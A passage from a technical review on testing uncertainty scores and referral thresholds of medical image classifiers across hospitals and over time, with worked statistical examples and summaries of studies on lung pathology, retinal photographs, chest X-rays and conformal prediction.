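Some errors at a new site may also be disagreements about labels. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52.

### Separate hospitals for choosing and for reporting

A held-out hospital stops being a fair test once the developers use it to choose a method, even if none of its images were used in training. Suppose nine uncertainty methods all have a true error rate of 6 percent among retained cases, and chance moves each measured rate by a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest of the nine measured rates will average about 1.5 points below the true rate. A team that tries all nine at one hospital and reports only the best result would therefore publish about 4.5 percent, but the error rate at the next hospital would be 6 percent.

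The WILDS design avoids this by using different hospitals for the two purposes.

| Part of Camelyon17 | Source | Patches | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three hospitals | 302,436 | Fit the network |
| Familiar validation | The same three hospitals | 33,560 | Measure performance without a shift |
| Shifted validation | A fourth hospital | 34,904 | Choose settings and decide when to stop training |
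| Test | A fifth hospital | 85,054 | Report the final result |

Koh and colleagues urge developers to use the fifth hospital only for the final evaluation. They don't choose settings on the hospitals used for training because they want good performance under shift, and settings that look best without a shift may do badly with one. This happened with dropout in Jaeger and colleagues' transformer on the same tissue images.

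In their second round of experiments on retinal photographs, Band and colleagues took part of the tuning data from the same Indian collection as the test photographs. The radial ensemble's rise from last place to first is therefore evidence about what a clinic might gain by tuning on its own images, and much weaker evidence about performance in a country whose images were not used for tuning.

One validation hospital can still be a poor guide to the next hospital. On RxRx1, a standard network classified 19.4 percent of the images correctly in the validation batches and 29.9 percent in the test batches, mainly because the validation batches contained more of a rare cell type that the network handles badly. Camelyon17 has only five hospitals, so using an outside hospital to select the network leaves fewer for testing. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* instead selects the network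 using only hospitals seen in training, which leaves both outside hospitals for testing.

### Leaving out each site in turn

Developers can test a model on every hospital in their data by rotating which one they hold out. With five hospitals, they train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each hospital has been the test site once. Steyerberg and Harrell (2015) call this internal-external validation in *Prediction models need appropriate internal, internal-external, and external validation*. The final model uses the data from all the hospitals.

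The design shows how much results vary between sites and whether the same uncertainty method performs best at each. Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021) used it to compare eight prediction models across 225 general practices. They found that calibration varied more between practices for the more complex models, which an average over all the practices would have hidden. In Bungert and colleagues' skin-lesion data, the best-performing score also depended on which clinic was held out.

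Holding out each hospital in turn can't reveal a weakness that all the sites share. If all five are teaching hospitals in one country with recent scanners, the results don't show how the model would perform at a small rural clinic. The developers also don't test the final model on a new hospital, because they train it on all five and have none left. It is probably at least as good as the five models they tested, since it has more training data, but that is an assumption.

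The rotation also does not remove the problem of choosing and reporting on the same hospital. If the developers compare nine methods over the five test sites and report the average of the winner, that average is too good. They need a second rotation inside the first:

1. Set aside hospital A.
2. Among the other four, leave out one at a time, train each method on the remaining three, and record its error rate on retained cases at the hospital left out.
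3. Choose the method with the lowest average error rate over the four hospitals.
4. Train that method on all four and test it once on hospital A.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with each of the other hospitals in the place of A.

If each of the nine methods needs its own network, step 2 takes 180 training runs and step 4 another five. Reusing networks reduces the total to 95, because a network trained on hospitals C, D and E can be used both when A is set aside and B is left out and when B is set aside and A is left out. Scores that can be computed from the same network, such as softmax confidence and entropy, reduce it further. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* recommends this kind of nested procedure as a minimum for single-institution studies that have too few data for a separate test set. The folds in those studies are groups of patients, but testing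 for a new hospital requires each fold to be a hospital.

The five final results describe the whole procedure of choosing and training a method. If the chosen method differs between rounds, the data do not support calling any one method the best, and the team might as well use the simplest.

### The site as the unit

Suppose a team runs this procedure and gets error rates on retained cases of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 percent at the five hospitals, each with 2,000 retained cases. The mean is 6 percent. If the team pools the 10,000 patients and treats each as an independent observation, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5.5 to 6.5 percent. That interval is a precise estimate of the average across these five hospitals, but the team has only five observations for predicting the error rate at a sixth.

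A prediction interval answers it. This is a range that should contain the result at a new site with a stated probability, on the assumption that the sites are a random sample and that their true rates follow a bell curve:

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\, s\, \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}} ,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean over $n$ sites, $s$ the standard deviation between them, and $t_{n-1}$ a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer sites. The deviations from the mean are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6 points. Their squares add up to 50, and dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives $s = 3.5$. For five sites the multiplier is 2.78, and the square root of 1.2 is 1.10. The half-width is 10.8 points, so the interval runs from below zero to 16.8. An error rate can't be negative, so the sixth hospital should expect anything from 0 to about 17 percent.

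This calculation ignores sampling error within each site. With 2,000 retained cases and a rate of 6 percent, that error is about half a percentage point, so it hardly matters. With 200 cases it would be 1.7 points, and part of the spread between hospitals would be noise. A random-effects meta-analysis would then be better because it estimates sampling error and variation between hospitals separately.

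The shape of the distribution matters more with so few sites. If the team does the same calculation on the log-odds of an error, which keeps the rates between 0 and 100 percent, the interval becomes 1 to 24 percent. The hospital with the 12 percent error rate also has a large influence. The interval from the other four hospitals runs from 0 to about 9 percent, which excludes that rate.

More sites help, up to a point. The next table keeps the standard deviation at 3.5 points and changes only the number of sites.

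| Number of sites | Half-width of the 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot be calculated |
| 3 | 17.6 points |
| 5 | 10.8 points |
| 10 | 8.4 points |
| 20 | 7.6 points |
| Very many | 6.9 points |

Going from three sites to ten halves the uncertainty. Beyond ten, the interval stays wide because of real differences between hospitals. Most studies of uncertainty scores on hospital data have one to three outside sites per task, which puts them in the top two rows of the table.

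Few clinical models have been tested at enough outside sites to give a useful prediction interval. Van Calster and colleagues describe one exception, a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for calibration was much wider. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, but a new hospital could expect anything from 0.23 to 1.89. The model might predict about four times as many deaths as occurred in one hospital and about half as many as occurred in another.

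Two methods should likewise be compared by the difference between them at each site. Suppose a second method has rates of 4, 5, 5, 7 and 10 percent at the five hospitals above. Its mean of 6.2 percent is slightly higher than the first method's, and its rate is higher at three sites and the same at one, but its worst rate is 10 percent instead of 12. A team that has to guarantee a maximum error rate might prefer the second method, and should fix that criterion before seeing the results. WILDS similarly scores models on its satellite images by their accuracy in the worst region of the world.

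### Splitting by date

A temporal split needs data from only one hospital. Developers train on cases from before one date and test on cases from after a later one. They need the period in between for tuning, so that they don't tune on the test data. The satellite image dataset in WILDS, for example, uses images from before 2013 for training, 2013 to 2015 for validation and 2016 onwards for testing.

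In yearly retinal screening, the same person may have photographs from before and after the date that separates training from test data, and a network may do better on eyes it has already seen. Removing returning patients from the test set solves this problem but leaves only new patients, whose disease may differ. Reporting results separately for returning and new patients is safer.

A temporal split captures changes within a hospital, such as new scanners, new software, an ageing population or different treatment. A random split hides them because it mixes later cases into the training data. But a temporal split gives no information about other hospitals, and it reflects only the changes that occurred during the test period. If the hospital replaces its scanners a month after that period ends, the result may be out of date.

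In the evidence on clinical models, calibration fairly consistently worsens while the ranking of patients by risk holds up. Van Calster and colleagues give two large examples. In the first, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict acute kidney injury in patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, and tracked the models' performance to 2012. The AUC stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk of injury as its frequency fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, showed the same problem in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

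| EuroSCORE | Start of the period (2001) | End of the period (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Predicted divided by observed | 1.4 | 2.7 |

Its AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 over those years with no steady decline.

*Predicting personalized cumulative live birth rate after a complete in vitro fertilization cycle*, a study of fertility treatment in China, reports a similar result. The AUC of its most detailed model was 0.823 on the internal test set and 0.822 on the temporal test set, but the model passed a statistical test of calibration on the first set and clearly failed it on the second. This is weaker evidence because the later data also came from different sources, and with thousands of treatment cycles a model can fail such a test over deviations too small to matter.

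All of these models use tables of patient characteristics, not images, and none of the studies evaluated referral. If the pattern holds for image classifiers, a fixed referral threshold would become unreliable before the ranking of cases does. However, a stable AUC does not guarantee a stable AURC. If all predicted probabilities of disease rise without changing order, the AUC stays the same, but some healthy patients cross the decision threshold and become confident false positives.

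There is little direct evidence on uncertainty scores over time. The clinical comparisons in the earlier sections change the hospital, the collection or the form of the disease, and none ranks uncertainty methods on a split by date. The closest evidence is a test by Seligmann and colleagues on the WILDS satellite images, where ensembles kept their advantage over single networks on images from later years. This is only a hint, because buildings and roads change differently from patients and scanners. The gap would be fairly easy to fill, since any hospital with a dated archive can run a temporal split without obtaining data from another institution.

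### Matching outside patients to the source population

When a model does worse at an outside hospital, the model may be flawed or the patients may be different. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUC was 0.76 on development data and 0.64 on outside data. After adjustment for differences in patient characteristics, the median was 0.68. About a third of the loss came from the outside patients being harder to tell apart because they were more alike.

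Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose making this separation a routine part of external validation. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's data and then tries to reconstruct them, on the development patients. It reconstructs familiar patients well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error measures how unlike the development population a patient is. Each outside patient then gets a weight

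$$\omega(x) = \frac{f_{\text{dev}}(x)}{f_{\text{ext}}(x)} ,$$

where $f_{\text{dev}}$ and $f_{\text{ext}}$ are the patient's similarity to the development and the outside population.

In an invented example, 20 percent of patients in the development population and 40 percent at an outside hospital are over 85. At both places, the model is wrong for 4 percent of the younger patients and 10 percent of the older ones. Its overall error rate is 5.2 percent in development and 6.4 percent at the outside hospital. The difference comes entirely from the mix of ages, though it could be mistaken for a failure to transfer. Weighting the outside patients to match the development age mix, by 1.33 for the younger ones and 0.5 for the older ones, brings the outside error rate to 5.2 percent.

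Azizmalayeri and colleagues applied the method to a Dutch registry of patients who received a new aortic valve through a catheter. They held out each of the five largest hospitals in turn (10,693 patients in total) and predicted death within 30 days with a logistic regression. For four of the five, the Brier score was worse at the held-out hospital than in the internal test. After matching, the gap shrank or disappeared for Hospitals 1, 3 and 4 but not for Hospital 5. Under standard external validation, all four would have counted as failures.

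Hospital 5 had a death rate of 2.7 percent, against 3.4 percent in the development hospitals, and weighting raised it only to 2.8 percent. Patients with the same recorded characteristics apparently had a lower risk there. Weighting corrects for differences in patients' recorded characteristics, but not for a different relation between those characteristics and the outcome. It also fails if the outside hospital has too few patients of a kind common in the development data.

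Whether matching is appropriate depends on where the model will be used. If it will stay at the development hospitals, the matched result is the relevant one, and the outside hospital serves only as a check. If the outside hospital plans to use the model, the evaluation has to cover all of its patients, and a good matched result may not hold for those given low weights. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also make this distinction. For the second case, they recommend ordinary external validation first, then separate results for patients who resemble the development population and patients who don't, with the boundary at the 90th percentile of dissimilarity among the development patients.

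In all five hospitals, the Brier score was markedly worse for the dissimilar patients. Some of this difference may be due to sicker patients rather than a worse model. If a fraction $p$ of a group dies and the model gives everyone a risk of exactly $p$, the model is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.029 for a mortality of 3 percent and 0.074 for 8 percent. The AUC also differed between the two groups, so mortality probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

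The researchers suggest that a hospital could use the model with a detector that flags the most dissimilar patients and withholds their predictions. The dissimilarity measure would then serve as an uncertainty score for referral, and it would need the same tests as any other such score. The fetal ultrasound results of Wong and colleagues suggest that a good detector of unfamiliar images may be poor at finding errors.

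This study did not match images. Matching a retinal or X-ray dataset on age, sex and diagnosis would be straightforward, and it would help separate population shift from acquisition shift because it leaves the scanner's effect in place. Matching on pixels would be a mistake for this purpose. Every image from an unfamiliar scanner would look dissimilar and lose most of its weight, which would remove the shift the team wanted to test.

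### The dispute over external validation

Guidelines treat testing on outside data as a standard step. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes internal, internal-external and external validation, along with the study of differences between settings. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place where it was developed, and reports that such validation is still relatively rare in predictive AI research.

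Van Calster and colleagues support external testing but argue that it cannot show once and for all that a model is valid, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26 percent of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10 percent elsewhere, and every model had a lower AUC at the other centres. They also question journals that require one external validation in every paper presenting a model. This requirement gives researchers a reason to report only the hospital where their model did well. They recommend testing at many sites, a local study before a hospital adopts the model, and monitoring afterwards.

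Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They want each hospital to test a model on its own data before using it, and again at intervals. They point out that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, and that these may not resemble any hospital that will use the model. Hospitals also differ in how clinicians act on a model's output, which no outside dataset records. After the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, was criticized for its local performance, its developer announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients. Youssef and colleagues see this as an admission that one version can't fit all hospitals.

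Their argument is most convincing for models that use information about how a hospital works, such as those that predict which patients will be readmitted. Image classifiers appear less exposed, but the difference may be smaller than it appears. A retina looks much the same in Mumbai and in Palo Alto, but the hip-fracture network, which received only radiographs, still seems to have picked up which scanner took the image and how urgent the order was.

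Local validation also has limits, particularly for uncertainty scores. A small hospital that reads 1,000 images a year with a 5 percent error rate collects 50 errors, which is half the number needed under Steyerberg's rule and far too few to choose among nine methods. Someone also has to label images again each time the validation is repeated. Youssef and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model on local data, which changes the scores under test. In the retinal experiments of Band and colleagues, retuning alone changed the ranking of the methods at the same site. A hospital that fine-tunes has to repeat the comparison of uncertainty methods or accept that the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

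The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study, which is an external validation at the one site that matters to the hospital. The two sides still differ over a manufacturer that sells one system to a hundred hospitals. It has to choose an uncertainty method before it has data from most of them, and only a test across many held-out sites can guide that choice. Similarly, *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends local or temporal validation followed by a silent trial for a tool that one institution builds for itself, and considers testing across institutions particularly important when others will use the tool.

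## Checking a referral threshold before deployment

A hospital that installs a classifier gets one uncertainty method and one referral threshold. It needs to know how many cases the threshold will refer and how many errors will remain among the rest, which it can't learn from a ranking of methods. In a hypothetical example, a developer chooses a threshold that refers 20 percent of the source cases, and a new hospital uses the same threshold.

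| | Source | New site, same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Classifier errors | 100 | 200 |
| Cases referred | 200 (20%) | 400 (40%) |
| Errors among referred cases | 70 | 120 |
| Errors among retained cases | 30 of 800 (3.75%) | 80 of 600 (13.3%) |

Clinicians at the new site read twice as many cases as at the source, and the error rate among retained cases is still more than three times as high. Suppose a second method, with the same classifier and referral rates, catches 60 errors at the source and 100 at the new site, for error rates of 5.0 and 16.7 percent. The first method has the lower error rate at both sites, so the ranking carried over, but a hospital with a 5 percent limit could use neither method at the new site.

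The error rate among retained cases depends on three quantities:

$$\text{retained error} = \frac{e\,(1 - c)}{1 - r} ,$$

where $e$ is the classifier's overall error rate, $c$ the share of errors that referral catches, and $r$ the share of cases referred. At the new site this is 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.6, or 13.3 percent. If referral had still caught 70 percent of the errors there, the rate would have been 10 percent, so most of the damage comes from the classifier making more errors. To keep the rate at 3.75 percent while referring 40 percent of cases, referral would have to catch 89 percent of them.

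### The sequence of checks

Each check below answers a question that the ones before it leave open.

1. Lock the threshold on source data, along with the network, the preprocessing and the uncertainty score.
2. Apply the locked threshold unchanged at held-out sites, chosen as in the section on site and time splits.
3. Report the referral rate and the error rate among retained cases separately for each site.
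4. Recalibrate the threshold on a labelled sample from the hospital that will use the system.
5. Check the new threshold on separate local cases.
6. Run a silent trial, in which the system processes live cases and clinicians do not see its output.
7. Monitor the system after it goes live.

Step 3 needs both the error rate and the referral rate. A system can get a low error rate by referring nearly every case, and a low referral rate may only mean that the uncertainty scores at the new site are too low.

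### A locked threshold in lung pathology

Developers often choose a referral threshold after seeing the data they test it on. Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, point out that several earlier pathology studies chose thresholds by hand after seeing the uncertainty values of the validation data. A threshold chosen this way is fitted to the test set, and a hospital has no such data when it starts using the system.

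The researchers' own networks distinguish two kinds of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on 941 digitised tissue slides from one public collection. The software cuts each slide into small tiles and passes every tile through the network 30 times with dropout on. The standard deviation of the 30 predictions is the tile's uncertainty score. The software removes tiles whose uncertainty is above one threshold and averages the uncertainty of the rest to score the slide. A second threshold sorts slides into high or low confidence. The researchers set both thresholds by cross-validation within the training data.

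Each threshold maximises Youden's index,

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1 ,$$

where sensitivity here means the share of wrong predictions above the threshold, and specificity the share of correct predictions below it. In the invented example, the source threshold catches 70 of 100 errors and refers 130 of 900 correct predictions, so $J$ is 0.56. At the new site it is 0.25. Youden's index weights the two shares equally and sets no limit on the error rate among retained cases.

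The researchers then applied the thresholds unchanged to other slides. The table compares the dropout network's high-confidence predictions with the predictions of a standard network that answers every case.

| Test cases | Accuracy, standard network, all cases | Accuracy, high-confidence cases |
|---|---|---|
| CPTAC, 416 lung patients from several institutions | 85.3% | 97.5% |
| Mayo Clinic, 186 lung patients | 94.1% | 100% |
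| 700 squamous cancers from other organs | 98.6% | 99.8% (66% of slides) |
| 2,456 adenocarcinomas from other organs | 76.3% | 95.2% (59% of slides) |

This is good evidence that a threshold locked on source data can still separate reliable from unreliable predictions at other institutions. But the 100 percent figure comes from few patients. The system made high-confidence predictions for 71 to 95 percent of the Mayo patients, or about 130 to 175 people, depending on the amount of training data. Even with no errors in a group that size, the true error rate could still be around 2 percent.

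The researchers also ran the network on 4,015 slides of tumours that belong to neither of its classes. The threshold marked 78.5 percent of them as low-confidence, but the other 21.5 percent received a confident wrong diagnosis. If a hospital occasionally scanned such tumours by mistake, roughly one in five would pass without review. The threshold's benefit disappeared when the researchers trained on data with ten times as many slides of one class as of the other, perhaps because the rarer class then had at most 26 slides.

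### A locked threshold on retinal photographs

Dolezal and colleagues showed that high-confidence predictions were more accurate than predictions on all cases, which is a weaker requirement than staying under a stated error rate. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) tested the stronger requirement in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*. They trained an ensemble of three networks to recognise nine eye conditions in photographs from Bangladesh and set a confidence threshold on validation images so that the retained predictions would be 95 percent accurate. They then applied the same threshold to two outside collections, JSIEC and RFMiD.

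| Test images | Error rate, all cases | Referred | Error rate, retained cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test, 656 images | 9.1% | 12% | 5.3% |
| JSIEC, 260 images | 22.7% | 33% | 15.0% |
| RFMiD, 1,300 images | 42.5% | 41% | 33.5% |

The internal result was close to the 5 percent target. On RFMiD, the threshold referred more than three times as many cases, and a third of the retained predictions were wrong. Accuracy was still higher on retained cases than on all cases in both outside collections, so the threshold would have passed the weaker test.

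These rates imply that referral caught about half of the errors in each dataset (49 percent on the internal images, 56 percent on JSIEC and 53 percent on RFMiD). The error rate rose because the classifier made many more errors and the extra referrals were too few to offset them. A developer who tracked only the share of errors caught would have concluded that the threshold transferred well.

The outside collections are a hard test because naming a disease that is not among a collection's shared labels counts as an error. The internal error rate may also be too low, since the Bangladeshi photographs carry no patient identifiers and photographs of one patient may appear in both the training and test sets. Both problems could widen the gap, but neither is likely to explain a rise from 5 to 33 percent.

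In the same study, the decision threshold, which separates disease from no disease, failed on new data even though the ranking improved. Sourav and colleagues tested their system on 800 photographs from REFUGE, a glaucoma collection taken with other cameras. Adding a network that examines the optic disc raised the AUC for glaucoma from 0.807 to 0.885. But when they set the threshold to give 90 percent specificity on the source validation images, specificity on REFUGE was 26.4 percent, so the improved system classified nearly three in four healthy eyes as having glaucoma. With the same scores, a threshold chosen on REFUGE itself would have given 90 percent specificity and 70 percent sensitivity.

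### Corrections that need no local labels

One way to correct the scores without labels from the new hospital is to adjust for a change in how common each disease is. The software averages the predicted probabilities over the new images to estimate the new frequencies, multiplies each disease's predicted probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, and repeats until the estimates settle.

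Sourav and colleagues applied this correction to eight systems (three single networks and five ways of combining them) and measured excess AURC. On JSIEC it improved the ordering of cases for all eight. On RFMiD it worsened the ordering for six systems when predictions were limited to the diseases both collections share, and for five without that limit. For the ensemble in the table above, excess AURC (multiplied by 1,000, with the limit) fell from 56 to 36 on JSIEC and rose from 58 to 85 on RFMiD. The uncorrected values were so close that a hospital could not have used them to tell whether it resembled JSIEC or RFMiD.

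Like the correction that Godau and colleagues tested, the method assumes that only disease frequency has changed. On RFMiD, the networks often classified healthy eyes as diseased, so the estimated frequencies were probably wrong, and the reweighting would then have reinforced these errors.

Another approach is to fit the temperature on source data and keep it unchanged. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection, and fitted a temperature for each disease on 202 CheXpert validation images. They then tested on about 1,700 to 1,800 images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system.

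| Network and disease | ECE before | ECE after | Confidence in wrong predictions before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.833 | 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, pleural effusion | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| DenseNet-121, pleural effusion | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.702 | 0.741 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four cases. This was inevitable because all four temperatures were below 1 (between 0.746 and 0.820), and in a two-class task such a temperature raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. Temperature scaling hardly changed calibration at the second hospital, as the more informative ECE columns show, so the extra confidence did not help. The study covers one pair of hospitals and two diseases, and 202 images are few for fitting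 a temperature. Zhang and colleagues report a pneumothorax frequency of 3.5 percent in their CheXpert data. If the same frequency holds for the 202 images, the fit for that disease relied on about seven positive images.

A new temperature can also unintentionally change which cases the system refers, even if the referral threshold stays the same. With a temperature of 0.746, a confidence of 0.75 becomes 0.81. If the hospital refers every case with a confidence below 0.80, the system no longer refers that case. The developer can avoid this by resetting the threshold after each temperature change, so that the system refers the same source cases as before.

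### Recalibrating on local cases

In the invented example, the new hospital labels all 1,000 of its cases and looks for a threshold that restores the old error rate.

| Cases referred | Errors caught | Errors among retained cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 of 200 | 130 of 800 (16.3%) |
| 40% | 120 of 200 | 80 of 600 (13.3%) |
| 60% | 165 of 200 | 35 of 400 (8.8%) |
| 75% | 190 of 200 | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |

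The first row shows the result of fixing the workload at 20 percent, which needs no labels but gives the worst error rate. In the last row, the error rate is nearly back to the original, but clinicians read three quarters of the cases. By recalibrating, the hospital can only choose among the points on the curve that the classifier and its scores provide. If every point is unacceptable, the hospital needs a better classifier or should not use one.

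The 4.0 percent is also optimistic, because the hospital picked that threshold for its low error rate on these same cases. Ten errors in 250 cases are compatible with a true rate of nearly 7 percent. Step 5 therefore uses new cases from other patients. If the hospital adjusts the threshold again after seeing them, it needs another new set.

### How many local cases

The number of retained cases needed to estimate an error rate $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95 percent confidence, is about

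$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p\,(1-p)}{m^2} .$$

For an error rate of 4 percent and a margin of one percentage point, this gives about 1,475 retained cases. A margin of two points requires about 370, and half a point about 5,900. If the threshold refers 40 percent of cases, the hospital has to process about 2,460 to retain 1,475. With the threshold in the table above that refers 75 percent, it has to process 5,900. A clinic that takes 50 photographs a day would reach 2,460 in ten working weeks, while one that takes 1,000 a year would need two and a half years.

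The formula assumes that cases are independent, but a network that misreads one of a patient's eyes is more likely to misread the other. If each patient contributes a photograph of each eye and errors in the two have a correlation of 0.5, the number of cases needed rises by half, to about 2,200.

A hospital that only wants an upper limit on the error rate can manage with fewer cases if the system makes no mistakes. With a true error rate of 1 percent, the chance of seeing no error in 300 retained cases is $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9 percent. So if 300 retained cases contain no error, the hospital can conclude with about 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. With one error, the same conclusion requires about 470 cases, and with two errors about 630. The hospital should choose the number in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the stated confidence wrong.

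Detecting a large failure takes far fewer labeled cases than confirming a small error rate. At the new site in the first table, 100 retained cases would contain about 13 errors, while the developer promised about 4. The chance of seeing nine or more errors in 100 cases is less than 2 percent at the promised rate of 3.75 percent, but about 90 percent at the true rate of 13.3 percent. A hospital can therefore label a few hundred cases first and stop there if the threshold has plainly failed.

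### Audited conformal prediction

A hospital can also use its local labels to train a second model that learns where the first one makes errors. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels for each case. In a two-class task, a set with one label is a decision, and a set with both amounts to a referral.

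Ordinary conformal prediction starts with $n$ labelled cases from the new hospital. It scores each case by how badly the classifier's output fits the true label, for example by one minus the probability given to that label. The cutoff is the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest score, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of prediction sets that miss the true label. With 500 cases and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, that is the 451st smallest. For a new patient, the prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If new patients come from the same population as the 500, the sets contain the true label at least 90 percent of the time, however poor the classifier is.

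That guarantee holds only on average, so a classifier can satisfy it by being right about 90 percent of the patients, even if the other 10 percent include everyone from the unfamiliar group and it is wrong about all of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the local labelled cases into two parts. They use the first part to train an audit model that predicts whether the original classifier is right about a given case. The audit model can use the image, the classifier's confidence and how far the case lies from the training data. They use the second part to calibrate the sets.

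There are two ways to use the audit model in the calculation. The first replaces the classifier's probabilities with the audit model's. If the classifier predicts disease and the audit model estimates a 70 percent chance that it is right, the new probabilities are 0.7 for disease and 0.3 for no disease. The second keeps the classifier's probabilities and requires 90 percent coverage separately among cases that the audit model rates as reliable and among those it rates as unreliable.

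The test on Camelyon17 used a classifier trained at one hospital and a target population in which 10 percent of the tissue images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 local labels, every method reached 90 percent coverage overall, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of that on the images where the classifier was least reliable. The audited versions covered those images better, with prediction sets of about the same average size. Retraining the classifier on the same few labels produced prediction sets that were too large.

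A second experiment mixed everyday pictures with copies that software had given severely reduced contrast. When 15 percent of the pictures were corrupted, ordinary conformal prediction included the true label for 53.5 percent of the least reliable cases, and one audited version included it for 81.9 percent. The audited version's prediction sets for those cases contained 7.7 of the ten labels on average, which is close to giving no answer and is the right behaviour for referral.

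The experiments were an easier test than a move to a new hospital would be, because nine tenths of the target images were familiar. Camelyon17 also has only a few slides per hospital, so patches from one slide probably appeared in both the calibration and the test images. Zhou and colleagues identify the quality of the audit model as the main weakness when labels are scarce, as they usually are in a hospital.

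Hospitals also care more about the error rate among retained cases than about coverage. Suppose the prediction sets for 1,000 patients reach 90 percent coverage, and 400 patients are referred because their sets contain both labels. Those 400 sets always include the truth, so all 100 misses fall among the 600 retained patients, an error rate of 16.7 percent. Reducing that rate to 4 percent with the same number of referrals would require 97.6 percent coverage, but raising the coverage target would also increase referrals. A conformal system therefore needs the same check on separate local cases as any other system.

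### The silent trial and afterwards

The local test uses selected and labelled cases, but in a silent trial the system receives everything the hospital produces, including photographs of the wrong eye, duplicate uploads, images from a portable camera and files that another program has compressed. Clinicians read every case as usual without seeing the system's output, so it can't influence their reports or harm a patient. Their reports provide labels with little extra work, although one clinician's report is a weaker reference than a panel's grade.

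The trial also measures workload each day, because an average hides daily variation. If a clinic takes 50 photographs a day and the threshold refers 40 percent, the average is 20 referrals a day. Chance alone would push the number above 25 on about one day in twenty, and a broken camera could keep it there for a week. Before the trial, the hospital should write down which error rate and which workload would make it abandon the system.

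Once the system goes live, clinicians stop reading the retained cases and no longer see the errors among them. The referral rate is easy to track and responds immediately. In a clinic with 500 cases a month and a 20 percent referral rate, chance would rarely take the number of referrals outside the range from 73 to 127. A number outside that range is a sign that something has changed, but errors among the retained cases can become more common even when the number stays within it.

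Estimating the error rate among retained cases requires a random audit. If clinicians read 100 of the 400 cases retained each month, they would find about 12 errors in three months at a 4 percent error rate and about 24 at 8 percent, which is enough to tell the two rates apart. The audit adds considerable work, doubling the number of cases clinicians read. It works best if the audited cases are mixed with the referred ones, so that the reader does not know which cases the system was confident about.

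### What corruption tests are good for

None of the steps above uses corrupted images, because tests on them can't be used to predict how a threshold will behave at a particular hospital. Corrupted images are still useful for answering questions about the software itself.

To test how far image quality can fall before a score becomes unreliable, a developer can blur the source images step by step, keep the threshold fixed and record both numbers at each step. The figures below are invented.

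| Blur width, pixels | Referred | Error rate, retained cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 22% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 29% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 31% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 24% | 19.5% |

Up to a blur width of 2, the score rises with the damage, and referral removes most of the extra errors. At 3 the score no longer rises enough to match the damage, and at 4 the network makes confident predictions on images too blurred for it to classify reliably. The developer can now add a rule that measures the sharpness of each incoming photograph and requests a new one if it is blurrier than the images at width 2. Simulated blur only approximates real blur, so the developer should test the rule on some photographs from a badly focused camera before relying on it.

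Corruption tests are also good for comparing software versions. Updates change networks, libraries and image processing, and the developer can run the same corrupted images through the old and new versions overnight. Because the images are identical, only the cases where the versions differ matter. If the new version makes 25 retained-case errors that the old one avoided, and avoids 10 that the old one made, the developer should hold back the update, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. The test may miss a regression that appears only on a new scanner, so an update that passes still needs the per-site figures.

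Corruptions let the experimenter control how much of the data has shifted. Zhou and colleagues raised the share of corrupted images from 10 to 40 percent in small steps, which would be hard to do with hospital data. A bad result can also save money, because an uncertainty score that fails on mild noise is hardly worth the cost of labelling images from five hospitals.

### Regulators and reporting standards

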